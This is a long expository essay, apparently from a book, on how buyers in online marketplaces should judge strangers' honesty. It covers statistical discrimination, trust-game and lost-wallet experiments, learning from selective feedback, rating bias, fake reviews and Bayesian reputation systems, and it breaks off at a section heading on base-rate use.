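Better information can remove the difference entirely. Suppose 6% of new accounts and 1% of established ones cheat, whatever the seller's ethnicity. Group A cheats more overall only because 60% of its sellers are new, compared with 20% of group B's. Once the buyer knows the account's age, knowing the seller's ethnicity doesn't improve the estimate. After the request, a new account in either group has a 44% chance of being honest and an established one has an 83% chance, so the buyer should refuse the new accounts and pay the established ones. A buyer who uses only ethnicity has chosen a poor comparison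 group, even though the statistic is correct.

### Two field experiments

Doleac and Stein (2013), in *The Visible Hand*, tested how buyers treat sellers of different races. For a year they advertised iPods on local classified sites across the United States. Each advert's photograph showed the iPod in a dark-skinned hand, a light-skinned hand or a light-skinned hand with a tattooed wrist.

Black sellers received 13% fewer responses and 17% fewer offers than white sellers without a tattoo, and the offers they received were 2–4% lower. The penalty for a tattoo was about the same size. Buyers who wrote to black sellers seemed to trust them less. They were 17% less likely to give their name, 44% less likely to accept delivery by post and 56% more likely to express concern about paying at a distance.

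Black sellers did worst in markets with high property crime and in the most racially isolated markets, which Doleac and Stein took as a sign of statistical discrimination. That is plausible, but dislike of Black sellers could also vary between places. If buyers were using local crime as a base rate, it was a poor one, because a neighbourhood's burglary rate is very weak evidence about people who advertise iPods.

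Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, studied Airbnb, where a host has to trust a guest. They used 20 guest profiles, identical except for the name, to send requests to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities. Hosts accepted 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from those with distinctively African American names. The gap appeared both among hosts who shared their home and among those who let out whole properties, and was largest among hosts who had never had a black guest.

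Turning guests away cost the hosts money, because a host who rejected a guest with an African American name found a replacement only about 35% of the time. Names can suggest social class as well as race, so the experiment doesn't isolate race perfectly. It also can't show whether hosts disliked these guests or expected trouble from them.

### Accurate and mistaken beliefs

Cui, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, tried to separate hosts' dislike of black guests from their expectations about them. They sent similar Airbnb requests under white- and black-sounding names. When guests had no reviews, hosts accepted those with black-sounding names 19 percentage points less often. When each guest had one positive review, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Hosts who simply disliked black guests would presumably still have turned them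 away, so most of the gap probably came from expectations.

Economists long tended to assume that statistical discrimination was accurate, but beliefs about groups can be wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag, Imas and colleagues, 2019) shows how this assumption misleads researchers. Suppose 3% of one group and 2% of another cheat, but buyers believe the figures are 10% and 2%. The true rates explain only a small part of the buyers' behaviour, so a researcher who relies on them may wrongly attribute the rest to dislike. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking people what they believe, or by telling them the true figures and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

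*Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?* (Laouénan and Rathelot, 2022) found that Airbnb hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than others for comparable listings in the same neighbourhood, and that the gap narrowed as reviews accumulated. Laouénan and Rathelot concluded that guests' beliefs explained the whole gap, and that about three-quarters of the initial difference came from guests underestimating the average quality of minority hosts' listings. These conclusions depend on the reviews being fair, since prejudiced guests might also leave worse ratings.

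These results weaken the claim that people who discriminate are just using base rates sensibly. Buyers have seldom counted how often sellers of each ethnicity cheat, and the one study here that tried to measure their error found it large.

### Whether morality raises the evidence needed

Even if the group statistic is accurate and nothing better is available, some philosophers think that believing the worst of someone on that basis is unjustified. In their view, called moral encroachment, the moral stakes of being wrong about a person can raise the amount of evidence you need to justify a belief.

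A standard example involves the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Perhaps most of the black men in the building that evening worked there, but her inference still seems wrong.

Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. We care what other people think of us and sometimes feel they owe us an apology for a thought. Basu holds that a racist belief therefore needs more support than a morally neutral one, such as a belief about the weather.

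Renée Bolinger argues in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* that the problem lies in accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled and no longer considering that it might be false. Her argument allows a buyer to think that a seller from group A is 45% likely to be a cheat, but restricts when the buyer may take it as settled that this seller is one. She points out that the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. One buyer's misjudgement loses an honest seller a single sale, but an honest seller from a stereotyped group may face the same misjudgement from many buyers.

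Critics reply that this confuses belief with action. How much a mistake would hurt the seller has no bearing on whether the seller will post the phone. The moral cost belongs in the decision, where the break-even calculation already has a place for it. Suppose the buyer counts refusing an honest person because of their ethnicity as a harm worth m pounds. Paying is then better when

p > L / (G + m + L)

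For the seller from group A, p is 55%, so the buyer should pay if m is more than about £67. The moral cost has changed the decision, but p is still 55%.

Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), adds that many racist beliefs fail ordinary standards of evidence, because the believer has ignored better information or treated a statistic about a group as a fact about one member. The woman at the club could have noticed how Franklin was dressed and that he was greeting guests, and the phone buyer could have checked the age of the account.

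Most defenders of moral encroachment say that moral stakes affect outright belief but not degrees of belief. In *Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment*, Fritz and Jackson (2021) argue that the reasons for thinking this about outright belief apply equally to degrees of belief, since it can also hurt to learn that someone thinks you are probably a thief. If so, defenders must either give up their view or accept that a buyer should sometimes hold a probability that differs from what the evidence supports, and so misjudge the odds of losing £200.

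The critics seem right about probabilities, which would be of little use if they depended on whom they might offend. Bolinger's version withstands this objection better than Basu's, because taking something as settled is partly a decision to stop checking, and moral considerations can reasonably affect that decision. A buyer who worries about misjudging sellers from group A can keep checking, for instance by asking every seller, whatever their name, to switch the phone on during a video call.

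## How people come by their expectations of strangers

Few buyers have ever counted how often sellers cheat, but most have some idea of how far they can trust people in general. Psychologists use the term general trust for what a person expects of someone they know nothing about. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* that evidence about a particular person then replaces this expectation. General trust therefore works as a prior, and Camerer and Weigelt's lenders seem to have had one before the experiment began.

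### Measuring general trust

The World Values Survey asks people whether "most people can be trusted" or whether you can't be too careful. The two answers are compatible, since a buyer who thinks 95% of sellers are honest may still want to be careful with £200. People's answers therefore depend both on what they expect of strangers and on how much they feel they have to lose.

Trust games measure general trust with money at stake, because a player's first move shows how they treat a partner they know nothing about. But the first move is an imperfect measure of expectations, since people often hand over money even when they think they will probably lose it.

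Some researchers ask players how likely their partners are to repay them, then compare the estimates with what the partners do. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two studies in which each player could keep $5 or pass it to an anonymous partner. If the player passed it on, the money grew to $20, and the partner could return $10 or keep everything. On average, players put the chance of repayment at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but 79% and 90% of partners returned the $10.

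Pessimism of this kind is common. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report in *Trust as a personal resource* that roughly three-quarters of partners in such games prove trustworthy, and that players underestimate this share by 20% to 30%. In 51 seminars for senior managers at an international bank, every group's estimate was at least 15% too low.

Laboratory partners may be more honest than strangers elsewhere. Dunning and colleagues note that players honour trust less often when the decision to trust them is completely private, and dishonest sellers in a marketplace have plenty of privacy.

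### Lost wallets

Economists have also tested strangers outside the laboratory. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45.

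Staff contacted the owner in 40% of cases when the wallet held no money and 51% when it did. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15, and the contact rate rose again. The researchers asked 299 members of the American public and 279 academic economists to predict the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Predicted by the public | Predicted by economists | Reported in the US, UK and Poland |
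|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

Compared with the three-country averages, the public overestimated how often empty wallets would be returned and underestimated how often full ones would be. Most people assumed that others become less honest as the temptation grows. A buyer who infers a seller's honesty from the seller's incentives makes the same assumption, which in this case predicted the opposite of what happened.

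Cohn and colleagues think that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing, and people they surveyed in the three countries agreed. Concern for the owner also seems to matter. Staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. Security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the effect of money, so fear of punishment explains little of it.

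The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* uses a 2019 poll that asked people how likely they were to get a lost wallet back if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. According to *World Happiness Report 2025* (2025), a release from the report's publisher, SDSN, wallets come back about twice as often as people expect. That comparison is probably loose, because a receptionist handed a wallet across a counter is in a different position from a passer-by who picks one up unseen.

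These experiments suggest that many people are more honest than others suppose, but they don't supply a base rate for sellers, because fraudsters choose to advertise phones while receptionists don't choose to receive lost wallets. Honesty also varies between countries, with average reporting rates ranging from 14% to 76%.

### Learning only from the people you trust

One explanation for excessive pessimism is selective feedback. Like Hardin's newcomer, people find out when they were wrong to trust someone, but rarely when they were wrong to refuse.

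Suppose 80% of strangers are honest, and someone starts with a Beta(2, 2) prior for that share, as if they had already met two honest strangers and two cheats. They gain £55 from a deal with an honest stranger and lose £45 to a cheat, so they trust strangers only when they estimate that more than 45% are honest.

| Deals so far | Estimated share who are honest | Trust the next stranger? |
|---|---|---|
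| None | 2/4 = 50% | Yes |
| One bad | 2/5 = 40% | No |
| One good, one bad | 3/6 = 50% | Yes |
| One good, two bad | 3/7 = 43% | No |
| Nine good, one bad | 11/14 = 79% | Yes |

One person in five meets a cheat on the first deal and never deals again. A few others stop later after a bad run, which brings the total to about 24%. The other 76% keep dealing, and their estimates of how many strangers are honest approach 80%. The estimates of those who stopped stay between 40% and 45%. Nobody gets stuck with an estimate that is too high, so the group's average settles at about 70%.

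A person who looked further ahead would give strangers another chance. After one betrayal the estimate is 40%, so another deal loses £5 on average. But if that deal goes well, the estimate returns to 50% and each later deal gains £5 on average. With three more deals after that one, the expected benefit is 40% of £15, or £6, which is more than the £5 expected loss. Someone who buys often should therefore be more willing to try again after an early loss than someone who buys once a year.

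Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect in 2001, naming it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In a 2005 paper, *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell applied the idea to impressions of other people. We avoid people we dislike, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones, unless we keep meeting the person anyway, as we do with neighbours and colleagues. Denrell suggested that this could partly explain why people think worse of groups they rarely mix with, even if they start without prejudice.

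Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the effect of selective feedback in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, they gave each of 120 participants €7.50 and showed them 56 short videos of other people. For each person, the participant decided whether to keep the money or hand it over. If handed over, it grew to €30, and the other person could return half. Some participants learned what everyone in the videos had decided. Others found out only about the people they had trusted, and a third group received no feedback.

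Participants expected 52% of the people in the videos to share the money, but 80% did. Paying participants for accurate estimates made no difference. Those who received full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. The pessimism persisted in the other two groups. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full feedback made the bias vanish, but 71% is still nine points too low, so the feedback seems only to have reduced it.

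Selective feedback doesn't fully explain the result, because participants who trusted some of the people saw plenty of good outcomes. Suppose a participant with a Beta(2, 2) prior trusted 28 of the 56, and 22 of them shared the money. The participant's estimate of the proportion who share should be 24/32, or 75%. To remain pessimistic, they would have to think that the other 28 were worse. If they assumed that all 28 were cheats, they would estimate 24/60, or 40%. People who believe they can pick out honest faces may take the good outcomes as proof of their judgement, and learn nothing about strangers in general.

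### Learning about one partner

A buyer who deals with the same seller repeatedly gets evidence about that seller. Duncan and colleagues did a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, of trust games in which people play many rounds with the same partner. They combined 404 results from 68 studies with 8,285 participants. For nearly every study, they measured learning as the change between the first and last amounts a participant invested with a partner.

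The partner's actual behaviour had by far the largest effect. For every extra ten percentage points of the multiplied money that partners returned, trust rose by about 0.3 standard deviations more over the game. The number of rounds and the participants' age, gender and continent made no clear difference.

Their estimates also imply that trust stayed level when partners returned about 42% of the money and fell when they returned less. In a game that triples the stake, a partner who returns 33% has repaid the investor's full stake. People may therefore lose trust even in partners who leave them no worse off, although some of the decline comes from games between real people, who tend to invest less in the final rounds.

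In the meta-analysis, telling participants what a partner would have done if trusted made no measurable difference. This may not contradict the 2010 experiment, because someone who trusts a partner in even a few of many rounds will learn about that partner anyway. The meta-analysis is also a weak test of this kind of feedback because it compared separate studies that differed in other ways.

Prior information about partners affected learning only when it concerned their morality or trustworthiness. After a bad report, the partner's conduct had about a third of its usual effect. Good reports made no clear difference, and neither did knowing whether the partner belonged to the participant's own group. The studies showed signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. Most partners in these experiments also returned half the money or less, so a bad report usually turned out to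 be right.

Learning less after a bad report isn't necessarily a mistake. A reliable report should count as much as many bad deals, so a few good ones should not outweigh it. However, Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) found that a brief description of a partner's character still influenced trust after dozens of rounds. Suppose two partners have each repaid 25 times out of 50, and a description counts as four extra good deals for one and four extra bad deals for the other. Starting from Beta(5, 1) and Beta(1, 5), a Bayesian would estimate their repayment rates at 54% and 46%. So after 50 rounds the description should still have a small influence.

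Fareri, Chang and Delgado (2012) found a clearer departure from Bayes' rule in *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*. Participants first played a computerised game of catch. One partner always threw them the ball, one never did, and a third divided the throws equally. They then played a trust game with the same three partners, who returned money at random about half the time. Participants invested less with the partner who had never thrown them the ball, although the throws did not predict whether that partner would return money.

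To study how beliefs changed, Fareri and colleagues used a common model of learning:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the partner repays and 0 if not, and the person's expectation moves a fraction α of the way towards it. With a beta prior, α is the same for good and bad outcomes. Hardin's newcomer, for example, would move a fifth of the way after either a good or a bad first sale. Fareri and colleagues' participants instead learned more from outcomes that fitted their first impression. The analysis covered only 18 people, so the finding needs support from larger studies.

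Prejudice can also supply a first impression. Duncan, Tölch and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, asked 73 White participants in Germany to rate the trustworthiness of twelve men from their photographs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The White men averaged 4.59 and the Arab men 4.16. Participants then played a long trust game in which some partners of each ethnicity repaid 75% of the time and others 25%. Afterwards, the ratings no longer differed reliably by ethnicity, mainly because those of unreliable White partners had fallen sharply. Ratings of reliable Arab partners rose a little, but this could have been chance.

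The participants saw what each partner would have done even when they chose not to trust him, so they didn't have to overcome selective feedback. Their investments still showed some effect of ethnicity. The researchers suggest that participants carried their new attitudes over to strangers, but the evidence is weak. After the game, participants rated unfamiliar Arab faces 0.23 points below White ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Another 83 people who had not played rated the Arab faces 0.28 points below the White ones, which is almost the same gap.

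The model that best fitted the German participants used a fixed α of 0.16 on average. A beta prior worth about five imagined deals would give about the same α on the first deal but only 0.04 after 20, because each new outcome matters less as the record grows. None of the models the researchers compared allowed α to shrink like this.

Wang and Warneken (2026), in *Trusting Wisely?*, had 96 children aged 6 to 11 play 20 rounds with each of two partners, one of whom shared 80% of the time and the other 20%. In each round the child could keep one coin or pass it to the partner along with three others, hoping to get two back. Passing the coins would earn an average of 1.6 coins a round with the trustworthy partner and 0.4 with the other, compared with one coin for keeping, so a child who worked out which partner was trustworthy should always pass to that partner and never to the other.

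The children trusted the reliable partner somewhat more often, but the difference did not grow as the game went on. At the end, 60 of the 96 correctly named the partner who had shared more, compared with the 48 that guessing would produce. Children who had expected more generosity before the game trusted both partners more.

In the best model for every age group, learning began from the child's own expectations and the learning rate, α, fell over time. In the oldest group, aged 10 and 11, α started at 0.31 and fell to about 0.01 by the second round with a partner, so these children learned almost entirely from the first round. For a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, α would fall only from 0.33 to 0.25. The children's first impressions were accurate only because the experimenters had made both partners behave in character for the first two rounds. Children who learned this way would keep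 trusting a partner who was honest at first in order to cheat later.

### Whether cynics judge better

A buyer who has stopped trusting strangers may think they now see people accurately, and others tend to agree. In *The Cynical Genius Illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht described two people to 195 participants, one who believed that most people would lie or cheat to gain something and one who believed that they wouldn't. On average, participants thought the cynic would do better on 70% of a set of mental tasks, such as solving a maths problem. When the researchers described the other person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", the figure fell to 56%, so part of the effect came from "idealistic" suggesting naivety.

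Stavrova and Ehlebracht studied data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries. Cynical people generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. More competent people were cynical mainly in countries where cynicism seemed justified, such as those with corrupt institutions, while less competent people were cynical regardless.

Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite studies in the United States and Germany, lasting up to nine years, in which more trusting people later earned more, even after the researchers allowed for education and earlier income. But they also mention a 2025 study that found no significant effect, and people with comfortable lives may trust more because being cheated would hurt them less.

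These findings show that cynics are not, on the whole, cleverer than other people, but they don't directly show that cynics are worse at judging whom to trust. Stavrova and Ehlebracht point out that intelligence is a poor predictor of how well someone can tell trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. Competent people may just be better at noticing how honest their surroundings are, which helps them set a prior but doesn't help them judge a particular seller. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynicism may be a sensible default for people who can't tell honest surroundings from dishonest ones, because it prevents the worst losses. Their distrust will be correct in a market full of cheats, even if they haven't noticed the cheating.

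## What ratings and reviews add

Online marketplaces usually show buyers ratings from a seller's earlier customers. The beta formula adds these ratings to the buyer's prior about strangers in general, as if each rating described a sale picked at random. But buyers choose whether to leave a rating, and satisfied buyers may be more willing to leave one. To use ratings correctly, a buyer needs to know how likely a good seller and a bad seller would each be to receive them, which depends on who leaves ratings as well as on how the seller behaves.

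### Who leaves a rating

Suppose 60% of satisfied buyers leave a good rating and 20% of dissatisfied buyers leave a bad one. A seller who satisfies 90 buyers out of 100 gets 54 good ratings and 2 bad ones, so the site shows 96% positive. A seller who satisfies 80 gets 48 good and 4 bad, or 92% positive, so a ten-point difference in satisfaction appears as a four-point difference in ratings.

If satisfied buyers are three times as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, the displayed odds must be divided by three to get the true odds. Displayed odds of 27 to 1, or 96% positive, mean true odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The phone buyer needs a 67% chance of a good sale, or odds of 2 to 1, and should therefore look for displayed odds of at least 6 to 1, or 86% positive. A seller displaying 80% falls short, even though 80% is higher than 67%.

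A missing rating is also evidence, because buyers who leave no rating are more often unhappy than those who leave one. The table shows how a sale by each seller can end, and how strongly each outcome favours the seller who satisfies 90% of buyers.

| After the sale | Seller who satisfies 90% | Seller who satisfies 80% | Likelihood ratio for the better seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rating | 54% | 48% | 1.13 |
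| Bad rating | 2% | 4% | 0.50 |
| No rating | 44% | 48% | 0.92 |

One missing rating means very little, but a buyer should worry if a hundred sales have produced only 30 ratings. A buyer who sees the ratings but not the number of sales misses this evidence, and a good rating then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04.

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a measure for eBay called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's good ratings by all the seller's sales, not just the rated ones. The two sellers above would score 54% and 48%. The measure ranks them correctly as long as satisfied customers of both are equally likely to leave a rating. If the weaker seller pestered customers until 70% of the satisfied ones left a rating, it would score 56% and overtake the better one.

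### Estimating what silence means

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimated how willing eBay's customers are to rate. They asked 1,000 American online shoppers to think of sellers as either high quality or not so good. On average, the shoppers thought that 69% of new sellers were high quality, and that a purchase would go well 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a lesser one. Hui and colleagues then took a model in which people are more likely to rate when a purchase has changed their opinion of the seller, and fitted it to eBay's records. The estimated baseline chance of rating was about 74% after a good experience and 7% after a bad one.

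This bias is much stronger than in the invented case. With satisfied buyers ten times as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, a seller who disappointed half of all customers would have about 91% positive ratings. A seller who satisfied only two-thirds, the phone buyer's break-even point, would have 95%.

By their figures, a good rating after a newcomer's first sale should raise the probability that the seller is of high quality from 69% to 80%. A bad rating should lower it to 34%, and no rating should also lower it, to 56%.

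In simulations by Hui and colleagues, 25 sales, which produced about 17 ratings, were enough to classify a seller correctly 95% of the time, despite the bias in which buyers leave ratings. Calling every seller high quality would be right 69% of the time. The simulated buyers knew which past sales had gone unrated and exactly why people stay silent, and the sellers' quality never changed. A shopper who takes a percentage rating literally will learn much more slowly, or learn the wrong thing.

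### What a good record is worth

Sellers with good records often also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so simply comparing prices overstates the value of the record itself. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several identities. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. In each pair, one lot was randomly chosen to be sold under his own identity and the other under one of seven new ones.

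Two pairs dropped out because of a pricing mistake. In the rest, Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his established identity and 56% of those under the new ones. Allowing for the unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, or a little over a dollar on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% less to nearly 19% more. Returning customers may explain some of the difference. People who had previously left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots listed under his established identity and 11% on the others.

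If an unsatisfactory lot is worth nothing and buyers expected 98% of the established dealer's lots to be fine, a premium of 8.1% implies that they expected about 91% of a newcomer's to be. They may have been roughly right. On one day in 1999, only 0.71% of sales by eBay sellers with short, clean records led to a neutral or negative rating, but if just 7% of unhappy buyers complained, as in the model of Hui and colleagues, about one sale in ten had gone badly. That estimate combines figures from different periods, though.

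The researchers then bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints that the goods were worse than described. In 35 further pairs, sellers without complaints sold 46% of their lots and those with complaints sold 40%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Buyers didn't pay noticeably less to the sellers with complaints either.

A Bayesian buyer should have counted a neutral or negative rating against a seller. In the 1999 data, sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings and one earlier neutral or negative rating had a problem on 2.50% of sales, three and a half times the rate for those with clean records. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders never saw the complaints. eBay's listings then displayed only the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones, so a bidder had to click through to see any complaints. The experiment was also too small to detect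 a modest effect.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a larger penalty by following eBay sellers over time. In the version published in 2010, the growth rate of a typical seller's weekly sales fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings did much less damage, but they arrived 25% faster than the first.

One negative rating may lead to more because the seller has less reputation left to protect and stops trying, or because buyers become readier to complain. Hui and colleagues examined negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. They focused on sales made before the mistaken rating but rated after it, so the mistake couldn't have changed how the seller treated the buyer. These sales were about one percentage point more likely to receive a negative rating, compared with a usual rate of around 2.6%.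 Good ratings also became more common after a mistake, so buyers weren't just joining in with a complaint. A second complaint is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the first, because the first helped to produce it.

Sellers also respond to the rating system. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and some may have returned under a new name. A blank record is therefore a slightly bad sign, because it could belong to a beginner or to someone who has abandoned an old one. They also describe sellers "buying a reputation" by making purchases to collect good ratings. eBay's score at the time combined the ratings people earned as buyers and as sellers, so it could include thirty ratings for paying promptly, which are almost no evidence that someone will post a phone they have sold.

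### How shoppers read the stars

Many shoppers have to weigh an average score against the number of reviews behind it. The better choice between products depends on the market's average, as it did with the two resellers. Suppose a typical phone case satisfies 80% of buyers, and a shopper gives that average the weight of 20 imagined reviews.

| Reviews | Positive | Estimated share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
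| 10 | 90% | 83% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 200 | 60% | 62% |

More reviews make a score more convincing, whether it is high or low. If two products both score 60%, the shopper should pick one with ten reviews over one with many more, because a bad score from only ten reviews might be bad luck.

In *The Love of Large Numbers*, Powell, Yu, DeWolf and colleagues (2017) offered participants pairs of phone cases with different scores and numbers of reviews. They compared the participants' choices with those of an "intuitive statistician", a Bayesian model whose prior came from real ratings. People tended to prefer the case with more reviews, even where both scores were low and the model favoured the other case. Powell and colleagues concluded that participants failed to draw meaningful statistical inferences.

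The researchers analysed 15 million Amazon reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's number of reviews and its average rating, according to Stanford News (2017). This weakens the argument that shoppers are right to favour products with many reviews because good products attract more buyers. It doesn't refute the argument, because the average rating may itself be a poor measure of quality.

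People seem to find popularity reassuring for other reasons. *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder) explains the bias with a model in which people try to fit the score and the number of reviews into one coherent impression, instead of using the number to judge how reliable the score is. Tan, Basu and Savani (2023) found that people were more likely to choose popular but lower-rated options after seeing graphs of highly variable rainfall or temperature, or after rolling dice with variable results. In another experiment, people exposed to such variability felt less anxious when they received the popular option. Rainfall has no bearing on which product is better, so at least part of the preference is not based on evidence.

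Even the average score can mislead. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with test results from the American magazine Consumer Reports. When two products had different user ratings, the higher-rated one did better in the tests only 57% of the time, CU Boulder (2016) reports. For someone who starts with even odds, this is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. User ratings also didn't predict resale prices, and they were higher for more expensive products. Many averages were based on too few ratings to be informative.

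Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising because consumers differ in what they want and how they use ratings. Winer and Fader also doubted that the mismatch matters much. They have a point, since a laboratory test can miss things a buyer may care about, such as comfort or looks. The 57% figure also covers products, not sellers. Someone buying a used phone needs to know whether it will arrive and match its description, and customers can judge this better than they can judge how a car seat performs in a crash.

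### Inflated ratings

In a sample of new eBay sellers, 98.6% of ratings were positive, but Hui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 81.5% of buyers were satisfied. Some of the gap arose because eBay once let sellers rate their customers, and buyers feared that if they complained they would get a bad rating in return. The economist Maryam Saeedi observed that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay ended this kind of retaliation.

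Ratings can also rise without any change in service. In simulations by Hui and colleagues, the percentage of positive ratings rose gradually for both good and bad sellers. Once a seller has a long record, one more purchase hardly changes anyone's opinion of them, so the extra motive to report a bad experience fades. Directly comparing the percentage for a seller with 500 sales with that for a seller with 20 can therefore mislead buyers.

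### Fake reviews

Suppose 96% of an honest seller's reviews are positive and only 20% of a bad seller's are. Each positive review then has a likelihood ratio of 4.8 in favour of honesty. If bad sellers write half their reviews themselves, all positive, 60% of their reviews will be positive and the ratio drops to 1.6. A negative review loses less of its value as evidence. Its likelihood ratio goes from 1/20 to 1/10, so it still divides the odds of honesty by ten.

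Multiplying the odds of honesty by 1.6 for each positive review would still be wrong, because a cheat who buys one fake review can buy fifty. A bought record is better treated as one piece of evidence. If 30% of cheats have a flawless record, bought or otherwise, such a record can raise the odds by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however long it is.

This matters to the phone buyer in the market where 5% of sellers cheat. After the request for a bank transfer, the odds of honesty are 0.95 to 1. A flawless record could raise them to about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance, which is enough to justify paying. If 60% of cheats could produce such a record, the chance would be at most 61%, which is too low. Both chances would be lower if cheats who ask for transfers were more likely than other cheats to have a bought record or a stolen account.

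Nobody can count fake reviews directly, so estimates depend on the detection method. The economists Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied restaurant reviews on Yelp and found that the site's software had filtered out about 16% of them as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. Restaurants facing more competition attracted more suspicious negative reviews, presumably from rivals. Research for the British government in 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake.

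An average rate of fake reviews, such as 15%, can mislead a buyer because the fakes are not spread evenly across sellers. If they cluster around sellers with weak records, most of a new shop's reviews may be fake even if most of an established shop's are genuine. The buyer needs an estimate for the type of seller they are considering.

Governments have begun to penalise fake reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule against buying and selling them took effect in October 2024. Britain has banned them since April 2025 and also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. These rules should deter established businesses more than fraudsters who plan to disappear quickly.

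A platform can also make ratings more expensive to fake. eBay accepts ratings only from people who have completed a transaction, so a cheat has to stage sales or make real ones.

### Software that discounts unreliable raters

Computer scientists have built reputation systems that try to correct for bad raters automatically. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes several that start from a beta prior and update it with reports of good and bad service. They differ in how they treat reports that may be false.

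The Bayesian reputation system ignores any rating that is far from the majority's. This works when most raters are honest. But if a seller has three genuine complaints and thirty paid positive reviews, the system ignores the complaints.

TRAVOS, another of these systems, learns how reliable each rater is by comparing their past reports with what happened. If a rater's reports get half weight, ten good reports count as five, and under a uniform prior the seller's expected rate is 6/7 (86%) instead of 11/12 (92%). The system needs a long history with each rater, but a typical shopper has never dealt with any of a seller's reviewers. A platform is better placed because it can see how a reviewer has rated hundreds of other sellers.

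Some systems also give old ratings less weight. If the software multiplies the earlier counts by 0.9 before adding each new sale, even an endless record weighs no more than ten sales, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. Under a uniform prior, a seller with hundreds of good sales then has an expected rate of good sales of 92%, which falls to 83% after one bad sale. If all ratings counted equally, a seller with 100 good sales and one bad one would still be at 98%. Giving old ratings less weight reveals sooner that a seller has turned dishonest, but it also means that a reliable shop never gets full credit for its record.

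*Towards Trust and Reputation as a Service in a Blockchain-based Decentralized Marketplace* (Olariu, Mukkamala and Aljohani, 2024) proposes replacing raters with a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal. The contract records whether the seller met the terms, and the system applies Laplace's rule to the results. The design also allows for sellers who are honest about cheap items before cheating on expensive ones. Missing or flattering reviews would no longer distort the count. However, while a program could record that a parcel arrived on time, it would have much more trouble finding out whether the phone inside had a worn-out battery.

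## Whether people use the base rates they are given

Buyers don't know what share of a marketplace's sellers are dishonest. If the marketplace told every visitor that it was 2%, the figure would help only those who took it into account when a seller did something suspicious. Psychologists test whether people use such a figure by giving them a base rate and a piece of evidence and asking for a probability.

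### Engineers, lawyers and taxicabs

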